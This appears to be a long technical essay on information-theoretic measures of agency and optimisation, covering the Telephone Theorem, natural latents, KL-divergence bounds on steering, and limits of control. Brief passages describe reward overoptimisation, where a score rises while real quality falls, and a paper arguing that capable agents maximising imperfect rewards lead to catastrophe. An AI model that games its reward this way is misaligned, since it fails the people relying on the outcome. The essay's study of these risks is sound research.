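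Chan, Lang and Jenner raise a related problem about what mutual information measures. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If a layer scrambles a message with such a function, the next layer holds all of the original information, but nobody can use it. Guests who receive an invitation scrambled this way can't read it, so they won't come to the party. The theorem therefore describes, at most, what a distant observer with unlimited computing power could learn.

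Information can also survive when no step is perfect. Wentworth calls this the big loophole, and illustrates it with pieces of string. Cut two strings to match the length of a first one, and throw the first one away. Then cut two new strings to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. In the first generation there are two errors, and the average of the two strings has an error variance of σ²/2. The next generation adds four new errors, which contribute σ²/4 to the variance of the average, and the one after that adds σ²/8. After n generations the total is

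σ² × (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ² × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

The average of all the strings never has a larger error than a single cut. If σ is one millimetre, the standard error after a hundred generations is still just under a millimetre. With only one string per generation, it would be ten millimetres and still growing. Keeping the error this small requires doubling the number of strings each generation.

The average length in one generation almost never equals the average in the next, but the difference between them shrinks, so the constraint becomes exact in the limit. Wentworth suspects that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit involves an average of independent errors in this way, but he hasn't proved it.

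Redundant copies protect the coin toss as well. Suppose each layer holds eleven copies, each wrong with probability 0.1, and passes on the majority value. The majority is wrong only about three times in ten thousand. After ten layers, 0.97 bits about the toss remain, compared with 0.008 for the single copy. This only delays the loss, and after ten thousand layers practically nothing is left unless the number of copies keeps growing.

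The same bit becomes more fragile if we store it in whether a layer of ten random digits contains an odd or an even number of ones. If each digit then flips with probability 0.1, about 0.008 bits remain after one layer, as much as a plain copy retains after ten. One wrong digit reverses the answer, whereas one wrong copy out of eleven makes no difference. The planner's invitation lasts for weeks because thirty inboxes each hold the whole message, just as each of the eleven copies holds the whole bit.

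### Information that seems to skip layers or come back

A reader pointed out that starlight seems to carry information across an enormous distance in a single step. Wentworth replied that the light still crosses many layers of almost empty space. It seems like one step because hardly any information is lost along the way.

Another reader doubted that every layer in between must hold the information. People who miss a remark can ask the speaker to repeat it, even a week later. An insight can also be forgotten, occur to someone again and end up in a book. The reader argued that in such cases the information disappears from some layers and returns in later ones.

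The proof rules this out only because a Markov blanket has to cut every path. One path from the remark to next week's conversation runs through the speaker's memory, so the layer includes that memory. If someone rediscovers an idea, the facts that first led to it were probably still there. Information therefore survives partly because people can ask again, which we would miss if we looked only at the obvious messenger.

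A party guest who has deleted the invitation can ask the planner for the address. A snapshot of the whole world on the 20th includes the planner, and some of the information that survives from the 1st may survive only in the planner's head. So moving across many layers in time doesn't necessarily take us away from the agent.

### What the theorem adds to the definition of an agent

Wentworth's account of agents works only if the channel between an agent and its target is narrow and changes little when someone moves the boundary.

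The theorem gives some reason to expect that moving the boundary changes little, because neighbouring layers far from M₀ give nearly the same probabilities for M₀. But a driver's skin and the car's bodywork are both close to the agent, where the largest losses of information may well occur. In the coin example, the first copy loses 0.469 bits and the tenth loses only 0.005.

The commenter with the uncharitable summary also noticed that the theorem keeps M₀ fixed and varies the distant end, whereas to move an agent's boundary we have to keep the target fixed and vary the near end.

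The target T is whether the party happens, which has at most 1 bit of entropy. As the boundary moves outwards layer by layer, the information it holds about T never falls and never exceeds 1 bit. So if a thousand layers separate the planner from the party, fewer than ten of the steps between them can add more than 0.1 bits. At every other step, moving the boundary by one layer makes little difference.

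So a small shift of the boundary is usually harmless at any finite distance, though many small shifts can add up. The argument doesn't show where the exceptions are, and they could be right at the agent. Suppose the planner tosses a coin to decide whether to have a party at all. Moving the boundary from just before the toss to just after it raises the information it holds about the result from zero to nearly one bit. Wentworth described to Chan, Lang and Jenner a more general argument of the same kind that doesn't need the layers to form a chain.

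The theorem does not imply that the "summary" that reaches distant places is narrow, because a deterministic constraint can involve one number or a billion. In a world where every layer is an exact copy of the one before, the theorem holds and the summary is the complete state of the world.

Wentworth wrote that distant parts of most physical systems interact through a much smaller summary. He called this claim "basically proven" if his proofs held up, but noted that he hadn't yet dealt with the size of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the claim is about that size. They agree that our universe has small summaries at large distances, but they base this on examples and intuition rather than the theorem. One of them later recalled finding little disagreement in a short exchange with Wentworth, but said that Wentworth's writing still seemed far too optimistic.

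The case for narrow channels therefore rests mostly on physics. Things interact locally, so influence has to pass through many layers, most of which add noise. The argument is strong for the molecules that hit a person's skin, but it doesn't quantify how much gets through.

The experimental evidence is limited. Wentworth simulated 1,000 random quantities, each the sum of fresh noise and weighted values of some earlier ones. When the links were strong, a single shared component accounted for about 99% of the correlation among the 100 quantities he looked at. Such a narrow summary was to be expected, because all the weights were positive and early values therefore built up. He and another researcher also tried to compute such summaries in the Game of Life, but he says this basically didn't work. A similar attempt on a neural network that generates images went better.

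The proof also does not use the direction of cause and effect. A public holiday on the 30th would affect both the planner's thoughts on the 1st and the guests' free time on the 30th. Those thoughts and that free time would then share information that did not pass from one to the other.

### Finite distances

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent many hours questioning Wentworth about the mathematics. He mainly objected that the results apply only to infinitely large systems. The world contains a finite number of windows, so a theorem about infinitely many variables can't explain why "window" is a useful concept. The theorem could still help if the infinite case were a good approximation to large finite ones, but for a related theorem, Soares had constructed an example in which the information in the infinite system wasn't the limit of the information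 in the finite versions.

Wentworth conceded that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite systems, though he doubted that this explained the whole disagreement. Chan, Lang and Jenner have the same worry about distance. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information long before it reaches another galaxy. Most of the information people care about also survives over some distance but is absent from the infinite limit.

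The complaint is justified for the deterministic constraints, which the theorem guarantees only in the limit. The data processing inequality, by contrast, holds at every single layer. If we know how noisy the layers are, we can sharpen it into a bound for finite distances. Mathematicians call such results strong data processing inequalities. They have the form

I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ η × I(M₀; Mₙ)

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the noise in that step. For a bit that flips with probability p, η is (1 − 2p)². With p = 0.1 this is 0.8², or 0.64, so each layer passes on at most 64% of the information that reached it. The coin toss starts with 1 bit, and after n layers at most 0.64ⁿ bits remain:

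| Layers | Bits left | Upper bound (0.64ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.410 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.00010 | 0.00013 |

A bound like this lets us call something far away without taking an infinite limit. After twenty such layers, almost no information about the toss can reach the target, whatever else happens there.

The bound is harder to use in the real world because η describes the worst case for the whole layer. If a layer has even two states that the next layer never confuses, η is 1 and the bound no longer implies any loss of information. Any conserved quantity, such as the energy of an isolated gas, has this effect. We can then apply the bound only to the information that remains once we know the conserved quantities. Redundancy also weakens the bound. For the majority vote among eleven copies, η is about 0.999. Nobody knows η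 for the month between an invitation and a party.

Strong inequalities do help with another criticism. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that all of Wentworth's definitions depend on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of the origin. Their positions share information, but their midpoint and the distance between them may share none, although the physical situation is the same. The number of layers is also arbitrary, because we could merge ten snapshots into one. But merging the ten layers of the coin example leaves the final 0.008 bits unchanged, and the combined bound is still 0.64¹⁰, so the loss of information is a steadier measure of distance than the number of layers.

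*The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) is Wentworth's own attempt at a result for finite distances. It concerns a network of variables. In each round, we pick some variables that aren't neighbours and redraw their values at random, with probabilities set by their neighbours' current values. Information moves at most one link per round, so after T rounds a variable's value depends only on the starting state and on random draws made within T links of it. Two variables more than 2T links apart have no draws in common, so they are independent once we know the starting state. The redrawing doesn't change the overall probabilities, so this independence also holds in the original network.

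This works for any finite T, so the theorem deals with Soares's objection about infinity. The starting state is as large as the network itself, but a summary of it would be enough. Wentworth writes that the summary is "hopefully much smaller" than the whole, though the theorem does not establish this.

### Natural latents

The Telephone Theorem needs a sequence of layers that somebody has chosen. In his later work, Wentworth mostly does without one and studies what separate parts of the world have in common. In *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?* (2022), he argued that redundant information, the kind that appears in many places at once, gives the same summary as the theorem. For example, any small patch of a turning gear shows how fast the gear turns. Once we know the speed, knowing how the metal jiggles in one patch doesn't help us predict how it jiggles in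 a distant one. However, Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof sketch for the post's first theorem was wrong and that the theorem itself might be false.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a cleaner version. They wanted to know when two reasoners who make the same predictions must also share a concept. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ, meaning a quantity in someone's model that they don't observe directly. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

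- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ.
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature is a natural latent for two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium. We can determine it from either portion, and once we know it, the molecules in one portion give no further information about those in the other.

An exact natural latent exists if and only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of some constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). This is the same kind of constraint as in the Telephone Theorem, but it links two regions directly, without a chain of layers or an infinite limit.

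The main theorem also tolerates errors. Suppose that Λ makes X₁ and X₂ independent except for ε bits of mutual information. Suppose also that another quantity, Λ′, can be inferred from X₁ with δ₁ bits of uncertainty left over and from X₂ with δ₂ bits. Anything that both parts reveal must have gone through Λ, so Λ nearly determines Λ′. For two parts, the bound takes one line:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + δ₁ ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + δ₂ + δ₁ ≤ ε + δ₁ + δ₂

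Two natural latents for the same parts of the world therefore nearly determine each other. If an agent and its target have a natural latent between them, two researchers who model the channel differently will still find essentially the same summary.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate case with a biased coin. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average of about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε is zero and, by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the majority, though the actual figure is about 0.04.

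Natural latents don't always exist, even approximately. One example is the bit X₁ that a single layer copies to X₂ with a 10% chance of error. If Λ is X₁, mediation is perfect, but X₂ leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Λ. If Λ is a constant, redundancy is perfect, but X₁ and X₂ still share 0.531 bits that Λ doesn't explain. Either way, the error is about half the message. After ten layers, the constant is a good natural latent, with an error of 0.008 bits, because almost none of the information has survived. With eleven copies per layer, the original bit is a good natural latent because almost all of it has survived. The theory works well in these two cases but is of little use between them, where Chan, Lang and Jenner locate most useful information.

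Two researchers on a Dovetail project found counterexamples to a companion theorem about approximate latents that each part reveals only with some randomness. Under the theorem, the errors should stay small when one redraws such a latent from one of the parts, but in the counterexamples they grew without limit relative to the original errors. Wentworth and Lorell at first thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. They later proved a weaker result that they hoped would rescue much of it. The bound above doesn't depend on the faulty theorem.

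For the party, X₁ might be the planner's home on the evening of the 1st and X₂ the guests' homes on the morning of the 30th. Both contain information about the date and address, the language everyone speaks, the layout of the city and the friendships between the guests. Λ has to include all of this, or X₁ and X₂ will not be independent given Λ. A natural latent would therefore contain the invitation along with much that existed before the planner did anything, and neither condition distinguishes the invitation from the rest.

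## How much steering can reach a distant target

Information can reach a distant place without steering anything there, as with the laser that sends a random string. In 2022, Wentworth proved a theorem about steering, a companion to the Telephone Theorem. It shows that a system never applies more bits of optimisation to a distant target than to its own direct outputs, or to any layer in between.

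The planner in the earlier example raises the chance of the party from 0.1 to 0.9. If 0.1 is the reference probability, this amounts to

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 2.5 bits

So the planner's actions on the 1st must depart from the reference by at least 2.5 bits. An invitation easily does, since typing one particular text of 200 characters departs from typing at random on 27 keys by about 950 bits. Almost all of those bits are lost by the 30th, because thousands of other wordings would have brought the same guests.

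### The proof

Call the optimiser's direct outputs M₀ and the layers beyond them M₁, M₂ and so on. Wentworth assumes that P, the distribution with the optimiser, and the reference distribution Q differ only in the optimiser, while the rest of the causal graph works in the same way. A given state of one layer then leads to each state of the next with the same probability in both cases:

P(Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ) = Q(Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ)

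As in the proof of the Telephone Theorem, we look at two neighbouring layers together and split the total in two ways. If we start with the nearer layer, the divergence for the pair is

D(P(Mₙ) ‖ Q(Mₙ)) + D(P(Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ) ‖ Q(Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ))

The second term is zero by assumption. If we start with the farther layer, the same divergence is

D(P(Mₙ₊₁) ‖ Q(Mₙ₊₁)) + D(P(Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁) ‖ Q(Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁))

Setting the two equal gives the loss between the layers:

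D(P(Mₙ) ‖ Q(Mₙ)) − D(P(Mₙ₊₁) ‖ Q(Mₙ₊₁)) = D(P(Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁) ‖ Q(Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)) ≥ 0

A KL divergence is never negative, so the number of bits can't rise from one layer to the next. The target is usually a small part of the last layer, but picking out that part works like one more layer, so it can't add bits either.

Suppose a bit is 1 by default with probability 1/1024, and an optimiser sets it to 1. That is log₂ 1024, or 10 bits of optimisation. Each layer then copies the bit with a 0.1 probability of error:

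| Layers | Chance of a 1 with the optimiser | Chance of a 1 in the reference | Bits of optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.101 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.181 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.336 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.446 | 0.03 |

Three quarters of the bits disappear in the first layer because copying errors alone produce a 1 there about a tenth of the time, and nobody can apply more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits by bringing about something that happens one time in ten anyway. The last term of the proof gives the same loss. It compares what someone who sees a 1 in the first layer should infer about the original bit with and without the optimiser. With the optimiser at work, the original bit was certainly a 1, whereas without it the probability of a 1 is less than 1%, because the 1 they see is nearly always an error. The difference between these two distributions for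 the original bit, averaged over what they might see in the first layer, comes to the missing 7.5 bits.

The loss depends on the layer. If the optimiser's bit passes through as eleven copies and the next layer takes the majority, 9.6 of the 10 bits survive. A strong data processing inequality, which we used to bound the loss of information, also applies here, but the bound is loose. For the single copy, it guarantees only that at most 6.4 bits get through.

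### Help along the way

The theorem assumes that any difference between P and Q comes from the optimiser, but other optimisers may well be at work further out. If the party has a caterer who makes any event a success, the caterer's effect is part of both distributions, so the planner gets credit only for what changes when the planner is at work.

The same reader suspected that a first optimiser could still make a second one more effective, which would produce additional bits at a distance. We can test this with a machine like the one the reader described. It takes a number from 1 to 128, divides it by four if it is 64 or less and by two otherwise, and rounds up the result. In the reference distribution, all 128 numbers are equally likely. The optimiser keeps the number at 64 or less, which is one bit.

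Without the optimiser, the machine's result has an entropy of 5.5 bits. With it, the result is one of 16 equally likely numbers and has an entropy of 4 bits. The optimiser has therefore lowered the entropy by 1 bit before the machine and by 1.5 bits after it. Its effect grew when measured by entropy, but the divergence is 1 bit in both places. Each of the 16 results already had a probability of 1/32 in the reference, and the optimiser only doubles it. The theorem therefore allows a small early push to lead to a much narrower range of outcomes later, provided that the world narrows the range by itself.

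### The second law of thermodynamics

Wentworth's theorem was already well known. A reader pointed out that it is in Cover and Thomas's standard textbook on information theory, in a passage on the second law of thermodynamics. Wentworth replied that he had assumed somebody had proved it before, but hadn't expected it to be in a book he owned.

Mathematicians call this result the data processing inequality for KL divergence. Cover, in *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?*, proves it by the same two expansions for Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the present one. If the same chain starts from two different distributions, the divergence between them never increases as the chain runs. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (2025) lists it among well-known lemmas, next to a generalised second law.

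The second law states that the entropy of an isolated physical system doesn't fall. This follows from the inequality if the reference distribution is uniform over N states and stays uniform. The divergence from it is then log₂ N − H, where H is the entropy, so entropy rises when divergence falls. Cover proves that entropy rises from every starting distribution only in chains that keep the uniform distribution uniform. The number machine doesn't, which is why a falling divergence didn't guarantee a rising entropy there.

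When a system exchanges heat with its surroundings, states of lower energy are more probable, so its equilibrium distribution isn't uniform. Merhav (2010) explains in *Data Processing Theorems and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* that the KL divergence from this distribution corresponds to free energy above the equilibrium level, which decreases over time. He also describes a family of other divergences that can't rise either. So the theorem alone gives no reason to measure steering in KL bits rather than with one of the others.

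The physical reading fits everyday experience of tidying. If the planner tidies the living room on the 1st and does nothing more, little of that order remains on the 30th. If the room is still tidy by then, someone has usually tidied it again in between.

If physics is exactly reversible, complete snapshots of the world lose no bits of optimisation, just as they lose no information. We lose bits when we look only at the room or describe the world incompletely. What remains of the tidying on the 30th is spread over the positions of molecules, where nobody can use it.

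Reversibility also restricts how an agent can create order. According to Daniel C's *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, an agent can lower the entropy of only part of the world, and has to compensate elsewhere. It can release heat into the surroundings, take the disorder into its own memory by measuring the thing it wants to order, or use up information it already shares with that thing.

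### Arrows that run backwards

The assumption that everything outside the optimiser stays the same is stronger than it looks. In Wentworth's diagram of the theorem, some arrows run from farther layers back to nearer ones, and one reader objected that this could invalidate the proof.

In the reader's extreme case, M₀ affects M₂, which affects M₁. Suppose each step copies the 10-bit example with a 0.1 probability of error. M₂ then receives 2.5 bits and M₁ receives 1.4, so the number of bits rises from M₁ to M₂. The proof doesn't apply because it needs the probabilities for M₂ given M₁ to be the same with the optimiser as in the reference. Here, when M₁ is 1, the probability that M₂ is also 1 is 0.99 with the optimiser but only 0.50 in the reference.

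Wentworth didn't think the direction of the arrows should matter. A chain can describe the same probabilities with all its arrows reversed. Since each layer is a Markov blanket between the layers before and after it, the layers should form such a chain whichever way the individual arrows point. He was less sure about graphs with mixed directions, and another commenter confirmed that one kind is different. If M₀ and M₂ both affect M₁, knowing M₁ makes M₀ and M₂ dependent, so M₁ doesn't separate them.

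Reversing the arrows is not enough to make the proof work. Cover discusses the same reversal applied to time. A reversed Markov chain is still a Markov chain, but its step probabilities depend on the starting distribution, so P and Q no longer have the same step probabilities.

We can find the right condition by adding a switch to the graph that is on when the optimiser is acting. The proof works if every layer is a Markov blanket between this switch and the next layer, and the arrows can then point in any direction, as Wentworth thought. The reader's example is a counterexample to the picture but not to the theorem, because M₁ doesn't separate M₀ from M₂. M₁ therefore isn't a proper layer, and the example fails the condition.

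In the party example, snapshots of the whole world at successive moments meet the condition, since nothing affects the past. But if M₀ contains only the planner's outputs, the condition fails when the planner reads the weather forecast before choosing a date, because the weather also affects the party directly. The steering gained by observing the weather must then be counted separately.

The reader also wondered about actions that change how something else works, such as persuading another agent to behave differently or causing a bacterium to divide. Persuasion poses no problem if the graph has a variable for the other agent's state of mind, because the same state then leads to the same behaviour in both distributions. Division is harder to handle because a graph with one variable for the bacterium has no obvious way to represent two, much as a fixed set of places couldn't track the fly.

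### What would have happened otherwise

Every number so far depends on the reference distribution, and the theorem leaves the choice of distribution open. The discussion under Wentworth's post shows how much the choice matters. A reader imagined an online game with 10,000 binary inputs per second, each a button that is pressed or not, and asked about the most extreme event a player could cause in an hour, such as every character in the game falling over dead at once. An hour contains 10,000 × 3,600, or 36 million, inputs. The reader concluded that the event must already have a probability of at least 2⁻³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ without the player, because otherwise even perfect play couldn't bring it about.

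This holds if "without the player" means random input. But other readers objected that when the player walks away, a game receives no input at all. The reference distribution then gives zero probability to every sequence that includes a button press, so a single press makes the divergence infinite and the bound no longer excludes anything.

Suppose instead that when the player is idle, each input has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an accidental press. An hour of play with presses at 10,000 particular inputs and nowhere else is then worth about 150,000 bits. The same hour is therefore worth 36 million bits, 150,000 bits or infinitely many, depending on what we imagine would have happened otherwise.

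One objector also found the bound trivial in the only case where it works. If random input would produce each possible sequence with probability p, then whatever the player's sequence leads to would have a probability of at least p under random input, which is obvious without the theorem. This objection is fair for a player who picks a single sequence, but the theorem adds something when the steering only partly succeeds, or when we want to know how much of it is left at an intermediate layer.

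Wentworth agreed with a commenter that the origin of the reference distribution was outside the scope of this work, much like the origin of the probabilities in statistical mechanics. He had suggested four reference distributions in the post, and they measure quite different things.

The first reference is uniform randomness. Comparing outputs with it measures how orderly they are, whatever the reason for the order. A uniform reference ensures that only narrowing counts, which the shaken marble showed is not true of other references. The reader with the backward arrows had the same worry about shifts. If somebody turns up the heating so that a room's temperature varies around 30 degrees instead of 20, with a standard deviation of one degree, the divergence is 72 bits even though the spread is unchanged. But a uniform reference also gives a very high score to a rock that lies still for a month,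 since random motion would hardly ever look like that.

The second reference keeps the probabilities of the individual outputs but makes them independent of each other, so the bits measure coordination. If two friends each bring either food or drinks, and they have agreed that exactly one of them will bring food, they score one bit. A player who holds down the right button for an hour scores nothing, even if this wins the game.

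Wentworth suggests comparing a trained neural network's outputs with those of the same network before training, when its internal settings are random. This measures everything that training changed, including behaviors that serve no purpose.

The last reference is for systems that search through candidates, and consists of the first candidates they try. It measures what the search adds and leaves out whatever went into producing good candidates in the first place. Here, researchers have worked out the numbers. In a common method called best-of-n, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a scoring program rates them, and the system keeps the best one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains a proof that this can't move the system further from its reference than

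D ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

in natural units, which we divide by 0.693 to get bits. For a thousand answers, the limit is 8.5 bits. Many researchers had treated this formula as the exact value. It is too high when answers repeat: a model that always writes the same invitation gains nothing from writing it a thousand times.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same limit from the data processing inequality under weaker assumptions. Mroueh also shows that if very high scores are no more common than in a bell curve, the average score can rise by at most √(2D) standard deviations, where D is the divergence in natural units. For the thousand answers this limit is 3.4 standard deviations, and the actual gain for a bell curve is about 3.2. But the scoring program only approximates what people want. Mroueh recounts experiments by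 Gao and colleagues in which the score kept rising as the system moved away from the reference, while the quality it was supposed to measure got worse. A large divergence therefore doesn't prove that the system has achieved anything people care about.

### Is there a natural default?

Wentworth's other method, which counts by the length of descriptions, needs no reference distribution, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the number of bits saved equals the gain in utility, and the unit of utility is arbitrary. The planner's work saved 2.4 bits when the party had a utility of 3. If we assign the same party a utility of 6 and change nothing else, the saving doubles to 4.8 bits. A reference distribution avoids this problem, but using one means we have to choose a default again.

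In the discussion of that post, one commenter argued that finding the default distribution is the entire problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, but to include this in the default distribution, we must already know how hard things are, which is what we wanted to measure. The commenter also imagined one button that brings about the best possible world and another that delivers a taco. By Yudkowsky's measure, pressing the first shows vastly more optimisation, though both are equally easy to press.

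Wentworth's theorem handles the two buttons well if our reference is someone who presses one of them at random. Pressing either button is then one bit, so the effect on the world is at most one bit. This makes the two buttons equal, as the commenter thought they should be, but it also means that the number doesn't distinguish a perfect world from a taco.

Others objected that the measure depends on what an observer knows. An observer who knew everything would never be surprised, so nothing would count as an optimiser. The reply was that the measure is based on how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were at work, so knowing about the optimiser makes no difference. But the measure still depends on what the observer knows about everything else. Suppose we learn that the guests had already half agreed to meet on the 30th, and so raise the reference probability of the party from 0.1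 to 0.8. The planner's contribution falls from 2.5 bits to 0.05, although the planner did the same work. This seems right if 0.8 is closer to the true probability of the party without the planner.

Daniel C proposes a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs: algorithmic entropy, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of a system's state. A gas with all its molecules in one corner has low algorithmic entropy regardless of who observes it. The length depends somewhat on the type of computer, though he cites an argument that the effect is small for realistic ones. Algorithmic entropy could replace the uniform reference, since both measure order, but not a reference that concerns the optimiser's absence. A salt crystal, for example, has the same short description whether someone grew it on purpose or found it in a cave.

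### A few lines of code

Another reader took the theorem to an extreme. Suppose someone sends a few lines of code to a distant server, and the code starts an artificial superintelligence that then optimises every aspect of the world. The sender has applied only a few bits, because a person might type those lines by chance with a probability that isn't very small. If the code is 100 characters long and the keyboard has 64 keys, the sender has applied 600 bits, a sixty-thousandth of what the game player achieves in an hour against random input.

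The theorem holds in this case. The server would run the same code no matter who or what typed it, so even the random typist transforms the world with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, and the sender only makes it certain. Everything the superintelligence does afterwards is part of the world's response in both distributions. If we instead compare the superintelligence's own outputs with random ones, it may apply billions of bits. The two figures are consistent because they have different references. But bits can decline with distance from the sender while far stronger steering that the sender set off spreads through the world.

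The reply to the reader was that a few bits don't let the sender choose what the superintelligence will pursue. Steering the world towards one specific goal takes extra bits, and without them it goes wherever such a system was likely to take it anyway. We can split the count accordingly:

bits = log₂(1 / chance of starting any superintelligence) + log₂(1 / chance that it has this goal)

Suppose random typing is equally likely to produce any of a million goals. Choosing one of them then takes 20 bits beyond the first 600, so 10 extra bits would only narrow the choice to about a thousand.

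Bits can therefore still measure control over the outcome, but a sender may be able to do enormous harm without choosing a goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a designer who tries to convey human preferences to a very capable agent, which then maximises a reward that only approximates those preferences. The paper measures how much the reward reflects the preferences by the mutual information between them, which is an average KL divergence, and proves that the designer's message must contain at least that many bits.

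Both of their baselines are robots given zero bits of information about what people want. One, controlled by an untrained network, falls over and lies there. The other, a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward, might rearrange the world until it looks nothing like the one we know. Marklund and colleagues argue that nearly any fixed goal about outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, and that specifying a safe one would take prohibitively many bits. Their proofs assume certain conditions on the environment and an agent that finds the best policy for its reward, so real systems may behave less badly. If they are right, though, a few bits may be enough to bring about a bad future, even though they can't select a good one from among many bad ones.

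The number of bits measures how far someone has shifted the odds from what they would otherwise have been. It doesn't measure how much of the world changes as a result, or whether anyone would want the change. An alarm set to go off when a system applies more than a million bits would interrupt the game player within minutes, but it wouldn't go off when the other person sends the code.

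## How observation adds to steering, and how potential influence is measured

Suppose that exactly one of the next two Saturdays will be dry, and each is equally likely to be the dry one. Someone planning a party without a forecast has a 50% chance of picking the dry day, and a perfect forecast raises that to 100%. The theorem that bits of optimisation can only decline with distance doesn't cover this gain from observation.

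Control theorists distinguish open-loop control, which means acting without observing the target's state, from closed-loop control, which means acting on an observation of it. A hand brake works open-loop and a thermostat works closed-loop. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much observation can help. Let X be the target's state before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards, and C the controller's action. Then

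H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

The left side is the entropy the controller removes from the target. ΔH_open is the most entropy any fixed action can remove from any starting distribution. The mutual information I(X; C) measures how closely the action depends on the state. So if a controller has three bits of information about its target, it can remove at most three bits more than ΔH_open.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an explanation of the theorem, compares ear plugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Ear plugs make the sound at the eardrum more uniform without registering any information about it, so their effect belongs to ΔH_open. Noise-cancelling headphones play the inverse of the incoming sound, which requires information about it. ΔH_open also includes the effect of a valley on a ball that rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts, because the valley removes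 all uncertainty about the ball's position without anyone observing it.

### The proof

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), give a short proof. Consider only the occasions on which the controller takes one particular action c. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind controller would do if it always took c, except that the target starts from the distribution P(X | c). It therefore can't remove more than ΔH_open:

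H(X′ | c) ≥ H(X | c) − ΔH_open

Averaging over all the actions gives

H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − ΔH_open

Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | C). Putting the two together and subtracting from H(X), we get

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X | C) + ΔH_open = I(X; C) + ΔH_open

The proof compares the controller with blind controllers that start from P(X | c) rather than P(X). This is why ΔH_open has to be a maximum over all starting distributions. *Proof Explained*, the sequel to the post about headphones, describes a game in which the more natural comparison fails. A computer holds a string of five binary digits and the player names a string. If they match, the computer's string becomes 00000; otherwise, the computer replaces it with one of the other 31 strings at random.

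Suppose only two starting strings are possible, with equal chances, so the entropy is 1 bit. A player who can see the string always matches it and removes the whole bit. The best blind player matches it half the time and leaves an entropy of 3.48 bits, which is 2.48 more than at the start. If we measured the blind maximum from this starting distribution, the most entropy the sighted player could remove would be −2.48 + 1, or −1.48 bits, but that player removes 1 bit. The blind maximum over all starting distributions is 0, which occurs, for example, when the string is already certain. The limit is then 1 bit, which the sighted player reaches.

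The theorem has a physical counterpart in Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that lowers the entropy of a gas by watching its molecules. Touchette and Lloyd calculate that each bit of information lets such a demon turn at most k_B T ln 2 of heat into work, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

### A bit that the controller may flip

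Touchette and Lloyd's main example is a single bit that the controller can either flip or leave alone. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A controller that can't see the bit can't reduce its entropy, because a fair bit is still fair after a flip. A controller that sees the bit can flip it when it is 1 and leave it when it is 0. The result is always 0, so the controller has removed 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information.

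If the observation is right 90% of the time, the final bit is 0 with probability 0.9 and has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The controller has removed 0.531 bits of entropy, which is also the mutual information between the bit and the action. One noisy copy of a coin toss preserves the same amount of information, since the controller's sensor reading is in effect a noisy copy of the bit.

A sensor that is always wrong is as informative as a perfect one. A controller that takes its readings as correct still removes the full bit of entropy, but the result is always 1 instead of 0. Entropy measures how spread out the possible outcomes are, regardless of whether anyone wanted them.

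Information can also be useless to the controller. Suppose the bit is 1 only 10% of the time, which gives it an initial entropy of 0.469 bits, and the sensor is again right 90% of the time. Its readings carry 0.211 bits of information about the bit. But a reading of 1 is now wrong half the time, because the sensor misreads a 0 as 1 in 9% of all cases and correctly reads a 1 in another 9%. The final bit is therefore 1 with probability 0.1, as before, whether or not the controller flips it when the sensor reads 1.

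### What one more bit of observation is worth

Wentworth once asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock. Touchette and Lloyd's abstract suggests an answer of at most one, but this is true only of the total. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a milder version of the guessing game, in which a string that the player fails to match simply stays as it is. All 32 strings are equally likely, so the entropy starts at 5 bits. A player who sees the first few digits copies them and guesses that the rest are ones:

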